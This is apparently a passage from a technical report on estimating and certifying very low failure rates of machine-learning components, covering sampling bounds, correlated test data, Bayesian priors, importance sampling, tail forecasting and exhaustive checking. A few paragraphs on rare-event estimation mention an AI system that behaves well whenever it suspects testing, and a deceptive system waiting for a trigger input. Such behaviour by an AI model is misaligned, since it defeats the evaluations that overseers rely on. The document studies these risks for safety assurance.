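In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) observe that the EU's AI Act and similar rules require high-risk systems to be acceptably safe but give neither a numerical threshold nor a way to check compliance. They propose a two-stage process that uses Hoeffding's inequality. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances the system must tolerate. The developer then shows by sampling that the system's failure probability is within the limit, without having to inspect the model's internals.

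The second stage uses two existing tools, RoMA and its extension gRoMA. RoMA takes an image that the network classifies correctly, applies many random disturbances to it, and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each one. If those scores follow a normal distribution, either directly or after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses the fitted curve to calculate how often a disturbance would cause an error. gRoMA averages the results over many images of one category, such as pedestrians, and adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality.

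Levy and Perl's worked example is a car's emergency braking system with a failure-rate limit of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour. They divide this limit among glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise, weighted by how often each occurs. They call the example a proof of concept, and it contains no sample count or measured failure rate. They say a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate in advance the sample size needed for 99% confidence in 10⁻⁹. The calculation gives at least 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples, which would take about 73,000 years to test at a million images a second.

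The fitted curve does not solve this. A probability of 10⁻⁹ lies about six standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution, where a sample of any practical size contains no scores. Checking that the scores look normal therefore can't show whether the curve is accurate that far out. Levy and Perl report that, for a language model with random typing errors, RoMA estimated a robustness of 94.44% and exhaustive counting gave 94.61%. An error of 0.17 percentage points is very good for most purposes, but it is more than a million times larger than 10⁻⁹.

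A more basic problem is that the procedure samples only images that the network already classifies correctly. A network that missed one pedestrian in a hundred in clean images could still get a perfect score, because the calculation would exclude those pedestrians. The certificate would therefore describe how often correct answers stay correct when the image is disturbed. The procedure also compares a probability per disturbed image with a limit per hour, without converting one into the other.

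Levy and Perl acknowledge several other limitations, including that random sampling may miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness. The first stage of their proposal is still sound despite these limitations. If an authority publishes a limit on the failure rate in advance, everyone has the same target, and a regulator can repeat the test on the same terms. But testing must be able to show that a component meets the limit.

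### Frames are not independent tests

Every sample size so far assumes that the tests are independent. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, show how much can depend on that assumption. They studied detectors that find cars using LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Each detector consisted of four networks trained with different seeds, and discarded a detection if the networks disagreed too much or had too little confidence. The target was a limit on the share of remaining detections that were wrong, averaged over frames.

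They used two public driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. Before computing any results, they fixed target limits of 10⁻², 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴, and two looser limits of 0.05 and 0.1 for exploration. Using part of the data for one condition, such as clear weather, they chose the highest uncertainty threshold that provably met a given limit, then tested that threshold under another condition, such as rain.

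The zero-failure bound sets a minimum sample size for each step. At a limit of 10⁻², choosing a threshold requires at least 299 independent units without a wrong detection. Testing it requires at least another 368, because the test uses a stricter error probability of 2.5%. At 10⁻³, choosing a threshold requires at least 2,995 units, and no condition had that many frames available for this step. Patel and Jung therefore could not select a threshold at either of the two strictest limits.

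Patel and Jung then had to decide what to count as one unit. The nuScenes validation set has 6,019 frames, but they come from only 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each, and successive frames are half a second apart. With the same detectors and recordings, their test was conclusive in 168 of 240 cases when they counted frames, but in only five when they counted whole recordings. All five were at the loosest limit of 0.1.

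Counting each recording as one independent sample is cautious, because two frames of the same street carry slightly more information than one. A common rule of thumb divides the number of frames by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames per recording and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With 40 frames per recording, the 6,019 frames would count as about 1,200 independent ones if the correlation were 0.1, and about 290 if it were 0.5. Patel and Jung have not yet estimated the correlation. They also warn that the true number of independent samples could be lower than the number of recordings, since some recordings come from the same drive and share a vehicle, a day and the weather.

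The same rule changes Pai's estimate for the sign detector. If the detector sees each sign in 12 images and its errors on those images have a correlation of 0.1, the team needs about 55,000 images, showing about 4,600 signs, to match the evidence from 26,393 independent images. If the detector always gets either all 12 right or all 12 wrong, the team needs 26,393 signs.

As with missed signs and false alarms, a limit on one kind of error is not enough. At a target of 10⁻², the thresholds that passed under a new condition kept at most 29% of the correct detections, and some kept almost none. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target for missed objects, with its own sample size.

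### Reusing a test set

The experiments with random seeds showed that a test score is misleading if the team used it to choose the model. The same is true of a zero-failure test. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a detector, all with a failure rate exactly at the limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing the test. If the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one version passes, and the team will submit that version.

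If the team fixes all 20 versions in advance, it can correct for testing them all by dividing the 5% by 20, which raises the required number of tests from 3/p to 6/p. The correction no longer works if someone studies the failures, retrains the model to avoid them and runs the same test again, because the new version depends on the test images. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) allows developers to evaluate several models on one test set, but warns that doing so without careful control invalidates the guarantees. EASA notes that an applicant who goes back to change the data or the training may have to create a new test set.

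At a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴, each new test set requires another 15,000 approaches. A team that expects to retrain five times should plan for 75,000 or, more sensibly, experiment on separate data and keep the test set for the final version.

Test images can also leak into training by accident. If a team divides its frames at random, one frame of a recording may end up in the training set and the next in the test set, so the model is tested on an image almost identical to one it was trained on. Assigning each recording as a whole to one set avoids this, although two recordings from the same taxiway may still be very similar.

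### Testing the wrong mixture

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows how an unrepresentative test gives the wrong figure. A classifier recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%, while another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the true accuracy there is 90.7%. Either tester could have found this by reweighting the results to match that ratio.

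Reweighting works well for cats and dogs because both testers had at least 100 of each. It is much less helpful for rare failures. Suppose the sign detector passes 15,000 approaches without a failure, but only 150 of them were in fog. Those 150 support an upper limit of 2% on the failure rate in fog. At an airport where a fifth of approaches are foggy, the detector could then fail in fog on 0.4% of all approaches, which is 20 times the limit for the detector. The team would need to test more foggy approaches to rule this out, even though it has no evidence that the detector is bad in fog.

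Patel and Jung found such a difference between clear weather and rain. With a threshold chosen in clear weather for a limit of 0.1, about 9% of accepted detections were wrong in clear scenes and 17% in rain. A standard measure of how well the uncertainty score separates right from wrong detections did not get worse in rain, so a developer relying on it would have had no warning. These figures assume that frames are independent, and the rain data came from only 24 scenes. A team would need at least 667 rainy recordings to choose and test a threshold for rain at a limit of 10⁻².

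Wiesbrock suggests cataloguing all the operating conditions that matter, assigning a probability to each combination, and drawing tests from the resulting distribution. The developer should keep dividing the categories until the failure rate is probably the same throughout each one. He admits nobody can do this systematically with realistic resources, but argues that a rough model is better than none. He also warns against combinatorial testing, a common way to save effort when testing ordinary software, because it picks combinations for coverage and ignores how often they occur.

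A team can partly check whether its sample matches the real conditions. EASA mentions standard statistical tests for simple quantities such as altitude, time of day and image brightness, but cautions that such tests may be too superficial for images, since no one can list every possible background. The tests can also miss a category that makes up one image in 10,000, which is common enough to push the failure rate above a limit of 10⁻⁵ if the component fails on those images.

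### Simulated tests

A simulator can produce millions of foggy approaches overnight, and the zero-failure bound applies to them just as it does to real ones. But the rate it supports is a rate in the simulator. The connection with reality is

P(fails in reality) ≤ P(fails in simulation) + P(fails in reality but passes in simulation)

Simulated tests can make the first term as small as the team likes. The second term depends on how faithful the simulator is, and the team measures it by recreating real approaches in the simulator and comparing the outcomes. To show directly that the second term is below 10⁻⁶, the team would need about three million real approaches with no failure that the simulator missed, which is as many as it would need to test the detector without a simulator. Methods that steer a simulator towards failures reduce the number of simulated tests but do not change the second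 term.

EASA prefers applicants to build the test set from real data and add synthetic data where appropriate, for instance at or beyond the edge of the flight envelope. It makes an exception for surrogate models, which imitate a slower and more detailed calculation. That calculation defines the correct output, so all the test data may come from it.

### When the labels are wrong

Finally, someone has to judge whether each answer was right. Suppose annotators make a mistake in one approach in 1,000, five times the rate the sign detector is allowed. In 15,000 approaches, even a perfect detector would disagree with them about 15 times, so it would almost certainly fail a zero-failure test. Fixing this takes little work, because the team only has to recheck those 15 disagreements.

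Errors that the annotators and the detector share are far more dangerous. Suppose the annotators overlook one sign in 1,000 because its paint has faded, and the detector, trained on labels from the same people, has learned to ignore such signs too. The test includes only approaches to labelled signs, so it leaves out approaches to these faded ones. The detector passes with no failures while missing at least one sign in 1,000. Rechecking disagreements between the detector and the labels won't reveal this, because both miss the same signs.

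To find these errors, the team has to check a random sample of recordings in which nobody reported a sign against a source more reliable than the original annotators. The airport's plan of its signs, combined with the recorded position of the aircraft, would be a good reference because it doesn't depend on anyone seeing the sign. If the reference method is wrong in one case in 1,000, the team can't use it alone to establish a rate of one in 10,000.

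Patel and Jung had a milder version of the problem. They counted a detection as wrong if it matched no annotated car, but KITTI's annotators had not marked every object. At one threshold, 1,536 of the accepted detections that they counted as wrong were within the camera's view, did not overlap an object of another class, and did not significantly overlap an annotated car. Patel and Jung did not measure how many of these were real cars that the annotators had left out. When they included another 2,454 doubtful detections, which were on vans or in areas that the annotators had skipped, none of the results that had held across all five random divisions of the data changed.

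The rule for matching a detection to a label also affects the count. Patel and Jung accepted a box if its overlap with the annotated car was at least 0.5 out of 1, whereas KITTI's own benchmark requires 0.7 for cars, so a box with an overlap of 0.6 would count as a success only under Patel and Jung's rule. For a safety claim, the choice of rule should depend on how large a position error the braking system can tolerate, and neither rule was designed with that in mind.

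## Arguing for rates lower than direct testing can show

Showing by testing alone that the sign detector meets its limit takes 15,000 failure-free approaches, and a limit of 10⁻⁹ would take about three billion. To claim a lower rate than its tests support, a team needs other information, such as engineering judgement, the model's behaviour around known images, a simulator or a record of near misses. Each of these comes with an assumption, and the claim depends more on that assumption as the claimed rate gets lower.

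### Adding a prior belief to failure-free tests

In Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution for their beliefs about the failure rate before testing, and updates it with the test results. Few assessors could defend a complete prior for a piece of software, but they may be able to defend a single statement about its failure rate, such as that there is an 80% chance that the detector fails in at most 2 × 10⁻⁵ of approaches. *Conservative Bayesian inference*, which Littlewood and other researchers in software reliability developed for conventional programs, needs only a statement of this kind. The assessor uses whichever prior consistent with the statement leads to the least favourable conclusion.

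Let L be the limit the team wants to demonstrate, ε the lower rate in its belief, and θ the probability it gives that belief. As before, a component with failure probability p passes n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so a failure-free run favours low values of p. The worst prior therefore puts the favourable share θ at ε, the highest value that the belief allows. It puts the rest just above L, where a failure-free run counts against it least. Bayes' theorem then gives

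confidence that p ≤ L = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − L)ⁿ]

The table uses the sign detector's limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and a belief that its failure rate is at most a tenth of that.

| Prior belief that the rate is at most 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Failure-free approaches for 95% confidence in 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16,400 |
| 80% | 8,700 |
| 90% | 4,200 |
| 95% | None |

With an 80% belief, the team needs a little over half of the usual 15,000 approaches. With a 50% belief, it needs more than 15,000, because 95% confidence means something different in each test. In the ordinary test, it means that a detector at the limit would pass at most 5% of the time. In the Bayesian test, it means a 95% probability that this detector is within the limit, and the worst prior for a 50% belief gives an even chance that it isn't. A team that starts with a 95% belief needs no tests, because it has already assumed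 what the tests were meant to show.

The method still requires a very large number of tests when the target rate is very low. If the limit is 10⁻⁹ and the team is 90% sure before testing that the rate is at most 10⁻¹⁰, it needs about 830 million failure-free tests. If the team is 94% sure, it needs about 210 million. The number would become feasible only if the prior belief were almost as strong as the final claim.

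An overconfident belief also weakens the test. A team that stops after 4,200 approaches would pass a detector exactly at the limit 43% of the time, compared with 5% for the full 15,000. Failure-free testing can't strengthen the belief either, because the worst prior can always put the unfavourable share just above ε, where a failure-free run hardly distinguishes it from ε. A team that starts with 80% confidence in 2 × 10⁻⁵ will therefore still have 80% confidence in that figure after a million failure-free approaches, although the ordinary calculation would support a limit of 3 × 10⁻⁶ from the same run.

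A single failure can reduce confidence in the limit to zero. The belief sets only an upper value for the rate, so the worst prior may put the whole favourable share at a rate of exactly zero, which one failure rules out. The team can prevent this by also stating a value that the detector's failure rate is unlikely to be below, but it needs evidence for that statement too.

### Where a prior for a neural network could come from

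An assessor may argue from inspection that a short hand-written program probably contains no faults. The assessor cannot argue this for a trained model, because its developers expect it to make some errors.

A supplier's track record is a more natural source. If nine of its last ten detectors had failure rates below 2 × 10⁻⁵, a belief of about 90% in the next one might seem reasonable. But showing that rate for each earlier detector would take about 150,000 failure-free approaches, in testing or in service. The new detector also has to resemble the old ones. Jordan's results with different seeds give some evidence of such resemblance, but only for networks with far higher error rates.

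Another source is the model's behaviour near images with known answers. Xingyu Zhao and others had earlier used Bayesian inference to reduce the test mileage that self-driving cars need, without explaining where the prior should come from. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, by several of the same researchers, suggests deriving the prior from the operational profile and from tests of the model's robustness. The team would have to use different approaches to form the prior and to update it, to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

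### Dividing the input space into cells

Dong and colleagues also use this evidence to estimate the failure rate directly. They divide the possible inputs into small cells, estimate what share of each cell the model gets wrong, and weight that share by how often inputs from the cell occur in use:

p = Σ P(cell) · u(cell)

Here u is the share of the cell that the model misclassifies. The sum is the earlier definition of failure probability with inputs gathered into groups, which reduces the labeling work. If images that need different answers always differ by more than some minimum amount, every image in a sufficiently small cell has the same right answer. A team can then label one photograph, generate a million slight variations by computer, and count how many the model gets wrong.

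Levy and Perl's certification proposal tests only disturbances of images that the network already classifies correctly. The method of Dong and colleagues improves on this by counting ordinary errors as well as sensitivity to small disturbances, since it treats a cell as mostly or wholly wrong when the network misclassifies its central image. They also prefer a proportion to the yes-or-no answer of a formal verification tool, which reports whether a cell contains any error, and a large network will almost always contain some.

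The next table groups the sign detector's cells by condition, with invented figures.

| Condition | Share of inputs | Average share misclassified per cell | Contribution to p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 0.950 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.95 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Fog | 0.049 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.49 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Low sun | 0.001 | 10⁻² | 10 × 10⁻⁶ |

The total is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, and almost nine-tenths of it comes from low sun. If low sun were three times as common as the team thought, the total would nearly triple. An error in the share of clear views would hardly change it. The estimate therefore depends most on how often rare conditions occur, which is the part of the operational profile that teams usually know least about.

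The assumption about labels can also fail. For the white patch in the earlier example, no cell is small enough, because identical images need different answers. Even where the labels are right, the generated variations may not resemble real ones. Random changes to individual pixels are easy to produce, but they don't show how the detector performs on a sign that is faded or partly hidden by a parked vehicle.

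For images, the number of cells is the main obstacle. A small greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 brightness values. Dividing each value's range into two halves gives 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, or about 10²³⁶. A team can examine only a sample of them, so it can again miss rare failures. Suppose the component misclassifies 10% of the inputs in one cell out of every 10,000 and none in the others, and all cells are equally common in use. The true failure rate is 10⁻⁵, but a random sample of 1,000 cells has a 90% chance of missing every bad one and giving an estimated failure rate of zero.

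Dong and colleagues tried the approach on synthetic and benchmark datasets, a simulated underwater vehicle, a physical ground vehicle and a healthcare application. They also revised an earlier version of the method to make it scale better. Such trials can show that a team can complete every step of the calculation on a real system. Confirming that a calculated rate of 10⁻⁶ is correct would take millions of operational tests, which the method is meant to avoid.

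### Making failures common and correcting for it

If a team has a simulator and knows roughly when the detector fails, it can simulate those situations far more often than they occur and then correct for having done so. This is *importance sampling*. Let Q(x) be the probability of input x in the simulated tests. As before, P(x) is its probability in use and w(x) marks the wrong answers. Then

p = Σ P(x) · w(x) = Σ Q(x) · [w(x) · P(x)/Q(x)]

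So the team draws inputs from Q and averages the quantity in square brackets. A failure that is a thousand times as common in the tests as in use counts as a thousandth of a failure.

Suppose the detector fails only when the sun is in a narrow band behind the sign, which happens in one approach in a million. The team simulates 1,000 approaches and puts the sun in that band in about half of them. Each failure has a weight of 10⁻⁶/0.5, or 2 × 10⁻⁶, so 500 failures in 1,000 approaches give an estimate of 10⁻⁶, with a standard error of about 3%. Sampling from ordinary conditions would need a billion simulated approaches for the same precision.

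The small standard error is trustworthy only if Q covers every important kind of failure. Suppose the detector also misses signs with a certain reflection from a wet surface, which occurs in one approach in 100,000. If the team's simulations never included that reflection, the team would still estimate a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ with a standard error of 3%, and could not tell from the results that the true rate was 11 times as high.

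The simulator must also match how often conditions occur in reality. If the sun is in the narrow band ten times as often in reality as in the simulator, the estimate is ten times too low. This error is in addition to any caused by the detector behaving differently in simulation than in reality.

*Multilevel splitting* works without knowing in advance where the failures are, but it needs a score for how close each test came to one. A team might simulate 1,000 approaches and keep the 100 in which the detector was least confident about the sign. It copies these, varies the copies slightly, and again keeps the worst tenth. If the sixth round reaches failures, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or 10⁻⁶, after several thousand simulated approaches plus any needed to vary the copies. The variations have to respect the operational profile, or the product of the six probabilities will be wrong. The score must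 also change gradually on the way to failure. If a sticker on a sign makes the detector fail abruptly, similar images without the sticker score as safe, and the score cannot guide the search towards the failure.

### Estimating failures without finding one

Both of these methods have to produce failures before they can estimate how common failures are. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for methods that can make the estimate without producing any. The Center, a non-profit, is mainly concerned with behaviour so harmful that it must never happen. Developers usually look for inputs that cause such behaviour and train the model to respond differently, but they may find none even though some exist. The Center is particularly worried about an AI system that deliberately behaves well whenever it suspects it is being tested.

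The proposal is to calculate the probability from the model's internal structure. In the Center's example, an output counts as catastrophic only if it is large in 20 particular directions at once. If a different internal feature controls each direction and each feature is active on one input in 100, the estimate is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far too low to measure by sampling.

The calculation assumes that the features are independent. If all 20 always became active together, the true probability would be one in 100, and the estimate would be too low by 38 orders of magnitude. Real networks will usually lie between these extremes, and whoever makes the estimate has to work out where a given network lies.

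One way to do such a calculation is to follow a probability distribution through the network, layer by layer. The analyst describes the inputs with a multivariate normal distribution, which has a mean for each number and a covariance for each pair. A layer's output is usually not normally distributed, so the analyst approximates it with the normal distribution that has the same means and covariances. Repeating this up to the last layer gives a probability of failure without running the network on any particular input.

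The Center considers this scheme fundamentally flawed and gives an example. The first layer of a network computes a complicated yes-or-no function h(x) and passes on both x and the answer. The next layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two answers agree. They always agree, so the output is always 1. But if h is too complicated for the analyst's approximation to capture, the method treats the two answers as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of agreement. If an output of 1 were a failure, the estimated failure rate would be half the true rate. With other functions the error could be much larger.

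It is also hard to estimate the rate of failures that may not exist. Suppose a model has N possible inputs and a 50% chance of failing on exactly one of them, but nobody can feasibly determine whether it does. A sensible estimate of its failure rate would be 1/(2N). If the analyst's distribution includes only internal states that real inputs can produce, the estimate can be nonzero only if a failing input exists. If the distribution also includes states that real inputs cannot produce, the estimate may count failures that can never happen.

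Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this kind of estimation for the Center. Language models predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. Wu and Hilton estimated how often a given token would be the top prediction for a random input, using small transformers with one, two and four layers. They defined eight kinds of random text, such as hexadecimal strings and jumbled English words, and drew each token independently of the others, so they knew the input distribution exactly.

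They measured the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind, and chose 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once. The measured values are imprecise at the low end of this range, since an output with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

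Two of the methods used importance sampling, with gradients to find inputs that made the chosen token more likely. A third, quadratic logit decomposition, split each recorded internal activation of the model into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Its estimate was the share of these that would produce the token. A fourth fitted a normal curve to the gap between the token's score and the highest score.

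Importance sampling did best, followed by the recombined activations. The normal curve barely improved on guessing the same constant for every token. This ranking agreed with the Center's earlier admission that its approach had not yet beaten importance sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods based on activations because a search for failing inputs can be hopeless even when the probability is easy to calculate. If a program outputs a 256-bit cryptographic hash, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen value, but 2⁻²⁵⁶ is a very good estimate of that value's probability.

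The scores in this comparison overstate how well all the methods perform. Many of the raw estimates were zero, for which the chosen error measure is undefined, so the researchers first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. An assessor of a real component would not have those true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) make this objection in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and propose an error measure that can handle zeros without this adjustment. On the same models and benchmark, they found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while the recombined activations gave estimates that were too high, especially for those tokens.

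The overestimates probably come from treating the two parts of an activation as independent when they are only uncorrelated. Parulekar and Liu applied multilevel splitting to the activations, and their estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered. They modeled the activations with a distribution that also treats the coordinates as independent, and they traced some severe underestimates for hexadecimal text to that distribution's poor fit in the tails.

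When overestimates and underestimates were weighted about equally, splitting did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. When underestimates were weighted much more heavily, recombining activations did better because its estimates tended to be too high. Underestimates are worse for an assurance claim because they can put an unsafe component into service. But this tendency to overestimate appeared in only three small models, so an assessor can't rely on it elsewhere.

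The experiments also cover only single tokens and artificial text, and Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the worrying behaviours involve long outputs or actions in the world. A better estimate for a given input distribution also can't correct for a wrong distribution. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a deceptive system that waits for one specific input it expects to receive. If the testers don't know about this input and can't generate it, they may learn nothing from their estimate.

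### Extrapolating from near misses

A team can also record how close each test came to failure and extrapolate from those results, without looking inside the model. Engineers similarly use a century of river levels to estimate the thousand-year flood. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) applies the idea to language models to predict behaviours that never appear during evaluation.

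Each prompt gets a score based on p, the probability that the model responds to it in the harmful way:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p. At high scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score often decreases roughly linearly with the score. The forecaster ranks the M prompts by score, assigns the i-th highest a share of i/(M + 1), fits a line to the log shares of the top ten or so, and extends the line to higher scores.

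Suppose a team scores 999 prompts and the ten highest scores lie exactly on a line. The tenth highest is −1.0, which corresponds to a 7% chance of a harmful response, and the highest is −0.5, or 19%. One prompt in 100 therefore reaches −1.0 and one in 1,000 reaches −0.5, so the score rises by 0.5 for each tenfold increase in rarity. The line predicts a score of 1.0 for one prompt in a million, which means a 69% chance of a harmful response. If a prompt counts as a failure when its response is more likely than not to be harmful, which happens at scores above 0.37, the line predicts a failure rate of about one prompt in 54,000, although no tested prompt scored near 0.37.

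The result depends strongly on the slope. It would be about one in 147,000 if the score rose by 0.4 for each tenfold increase instead of 0.5, and about one in 28,000 if it rose by 0.6. The result also depends on the shape of the curve. Jones and colleagues compared their line with a log-normal tail and found that the log-normal's moderate underestimates of the extreme scores led to extreme underestimates of how often a harmful behaviour occurs.

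*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses where such forecasts go wrong. Chance variation in the highest scores usually makes the fitted line too steep, so the forecast tends to be too high. Curvature in the true tail can make it too high or too low. The dangerous case is a rare kind of input that the evaluation misses. Suppose one prompt in 100 million is of a kind that usually makes the model comply with a harmful request. An evaluation of a million prompts will probably contain none of these, so the line will be fitted only to ordinary prompts. Ten billion prompts in use will contain about 100 of them.

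An earlier version of *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* presented over-prediction, the safer error, as typical. The later version includes a test on real user prompts marked as toxic, which measures risk as the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which the researchers chose because its error was large, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest risk among another 2,050, and the forecast was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude. That forecast extended the line only about eightfold, whereas a claim of 10⁻⁹ from a million tests would extend it a thousandfold.

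No forecaster can fix this if the common inputs carry no information about the rare ones, so Schwarzer and Niekum change the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, and adjust the model to reduce the error in forecasting from the evaluation set to the deployment set. In one experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret, and a few unusually effective attacks were normally absent from the evaluation set. Training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. The factor was 14 in another experiment, where an agent had to cross a grid with rare traps.

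A model can become more predictable by becoming worse. In one run without safeguards, the forecast improved while the highest probability of leaking a password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The researchers therefore normally let training adjust a score only in the direction that lowers risk. They also proposed a version that changes the model much less. On the toxic prompts, it reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and the forecast improved for 33 of 40 new sets.

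A team certifying a single component still needs data to use this method. Training requires scores for sets as large as the intended deployment, so the team would already have enough inputs to test the component directly at that scale. The method is more useful for making many forecasts from small evaluations, for instance as new tasks arrive. It has shown improvement only on kinds of tasks represented in training, which excludes the rare input that nobody has thought of.

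### Checking every input

If a component has few enough possible inputs, a team can test them all. The team then doesn't need a prior, a simulator or a curve, and the result is a statement about the worst case instead of a probability.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, do this for aircraft collision avoidance. The planned system, ACAS X, chooses its advice to pilots from a table that scores every possible instruction in every situation. The original tables take up hundreds of gigabytes, and even a heavily reduced version needs more memory than current avionics provide. A neural network can approximate the table in far less space, but it gets some entries wrong. The researchers therefore run the network on every situation in the table and store the correct advice wherever the network's advice differs. In flight, the system checks these exceptions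 first and uses the network only if the situation isn't among them. The researchers call the combination a *Safety Net*.

They built one for each of two simplified, open-source versions of the system. One version tells the pilot to turn, and the other tells the pilot to climb or descend.

| | Turning | Climbing or descending |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
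| Situations the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks and exceptions | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

A network that gave the wrong advice in more than 2% of situations would be unacceptable by itself. With the exceptions added, the combined system agrees with the table in every situation the table lists. With a less accurate network, the combined system would be just as correct but would need a longer list of exceptions. That list already takes up 99.4% of the space in the climbing and descending version.

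The researchers trained and tested the networks on the same data, which would normally invalidate the results. This is legitimate here because the data contain every situation on the grid, so the networks never have to generalize to a new one. EASA's objective of a quantifiable generalization bound, which is hard to meet for large networks, is then easy to meet because the generalization gap is zero for all listed inputs.

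The failure rate is zero only at the grid points. Aircraft also fly between these points, and the system rounds each situation to the nearest one. The turning version has 41 values for the direction of the other aircraft, on average 9 degrees apart. The original system interpolates between neighbouring points, so the two systems could give different advice in the same encounter even though they agree at every point in the table. An earlier study of Safety Nets used formal verification to cover the continuous regions between the points, but it considered only fixed speeds and a single value of the time to closest approach. Christensen and colleagues leave the extension of their own guarantee to future work.

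The guarantee also covers only agreement with the table. If the table contains bad advice, the Safety Net reproduces it, and if a sensor reports the wrong distance, the system gives the advice for that distance instead of the true one. These failures still need their own entries in the fault tree.

Size limits the method even in collision avoidance. The simplified turning version holds both aircraft at a constant 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full systems would have about 130 million situations per network for climbing and descending and 1.2 billion for turning. A computer could still check that many, but the networks and the lists of exceptions would be considerably larger.

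There are far too many possible camera images to check them all. Even a black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, and checking a billion of them every second would take about 40 trillion years. The sign detector also has no table of right answers to check against, so people have to label its images one at a time. For collision avoidance, engineers had already calculated the advice before anyone trained a network to imitate it.

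## Checking that the measured rate will hold in operation

The Safety Net agrees with its table in every listed situation, so for those situations it doesn't matter how often each one comes up. But a failure rate measured in testing depends on both the model and the input distribution, so it can change when the distribution changes, even if the model stays the same.

Suppose the sign detector fails in 9% of approaches in one hard situation, such as low sun on a wet taxiway, and in one approach in 100,000 otherwise. If the hard situation makes up 0.1% of approaches, the average failure rate is

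0.001 × 0.09 + 0.999 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 10⁻⁴

which is half the detector's limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴. Then the airport reroutes its traffic, and the hard situation rises to 1% of approaches:

0.01 × 0.09 + 0.99 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 9.1 × 10⁻⁴

The failure rate is now about nine times as high and well over the limit, although nobody has touched the detector.

The operator could notice this much more easily by counting hard approaches than by counting failures. In 1,000 approaches, the expected number of hard ones rises from about one to about ten, while the expected number of failures rises only from 0.1 to about 0.9. An alarm set at five or more hard approaches would go off in only 0.4% of batches of 1,000 under the old mix, and in 97% under the new one. Counting failures would take about ten times as many approaches to give an equally clear signal, and someone would have to establish the right answer for each approach.

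The team can also state the assumption in its claim. With these figures, the detector stays within its limit as long as the hard situation makes up less than 0.21% of approaches. An operator can check that condition if somebody has identified the hard situation and can recognize it.

### From a list of conditions to a distribution

An operational design domain doesn't say how often its conditions occur, and often it isn't obvious which conditions belong in it.

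Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, choose the conditions by working backwards from a hazard. Their example is a self-parking car that might hit a pedestrian hidden behind an object. They trace the causes through a fault tree and attach measurable conditions to them, including rain, fog, lighting, sun angle and speed. They divide each condition into categories with numerical boundaries. For example, rain is heavy above 0.77 centimetres per hour, and the worst class of fog cuts visibility to under 60 metres.

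Decision trees trained on simulated drives then refine the limits of the domain. A person needs to check the resulting rules. For example, for the same ranges of lighting, fog and sun angle, one rule puts every speed above about 44 km/h outside the domain, while another puts speeds above about 57 km/h back inside it if rainfall is below a limit.

Wiesbrock adds the frequencies in what he calls a *probabilistically extended ontology*. An ontology here is a structured description of the things that can occur, their properties and their relations. His main example is a driverless train. The ontology describes the track as a list of parts, each with a class of length, a class of curvature and a direction. Signals have a type, a state and a position along the track, and the weather has classes of wind, temperature and precipitation. Every combination of classes is an abstract test case and needs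 a probability.

Ten properties with five classes each have almost ten million combinations, too many for anyone to fill in those probabilities one by one. For such problems, engineers often use a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of which properties influence which, with a table of conditional probabilities for each property. Wiesbrock considers the tables impossible to maintain for a domain of this size, because one new category changes many of them. In his method, engineers only specify how often each class occurs, regardless of the other properties, and describe the dependencies with simple functions. An algorithm then calculates a complete Bayesian network from both.

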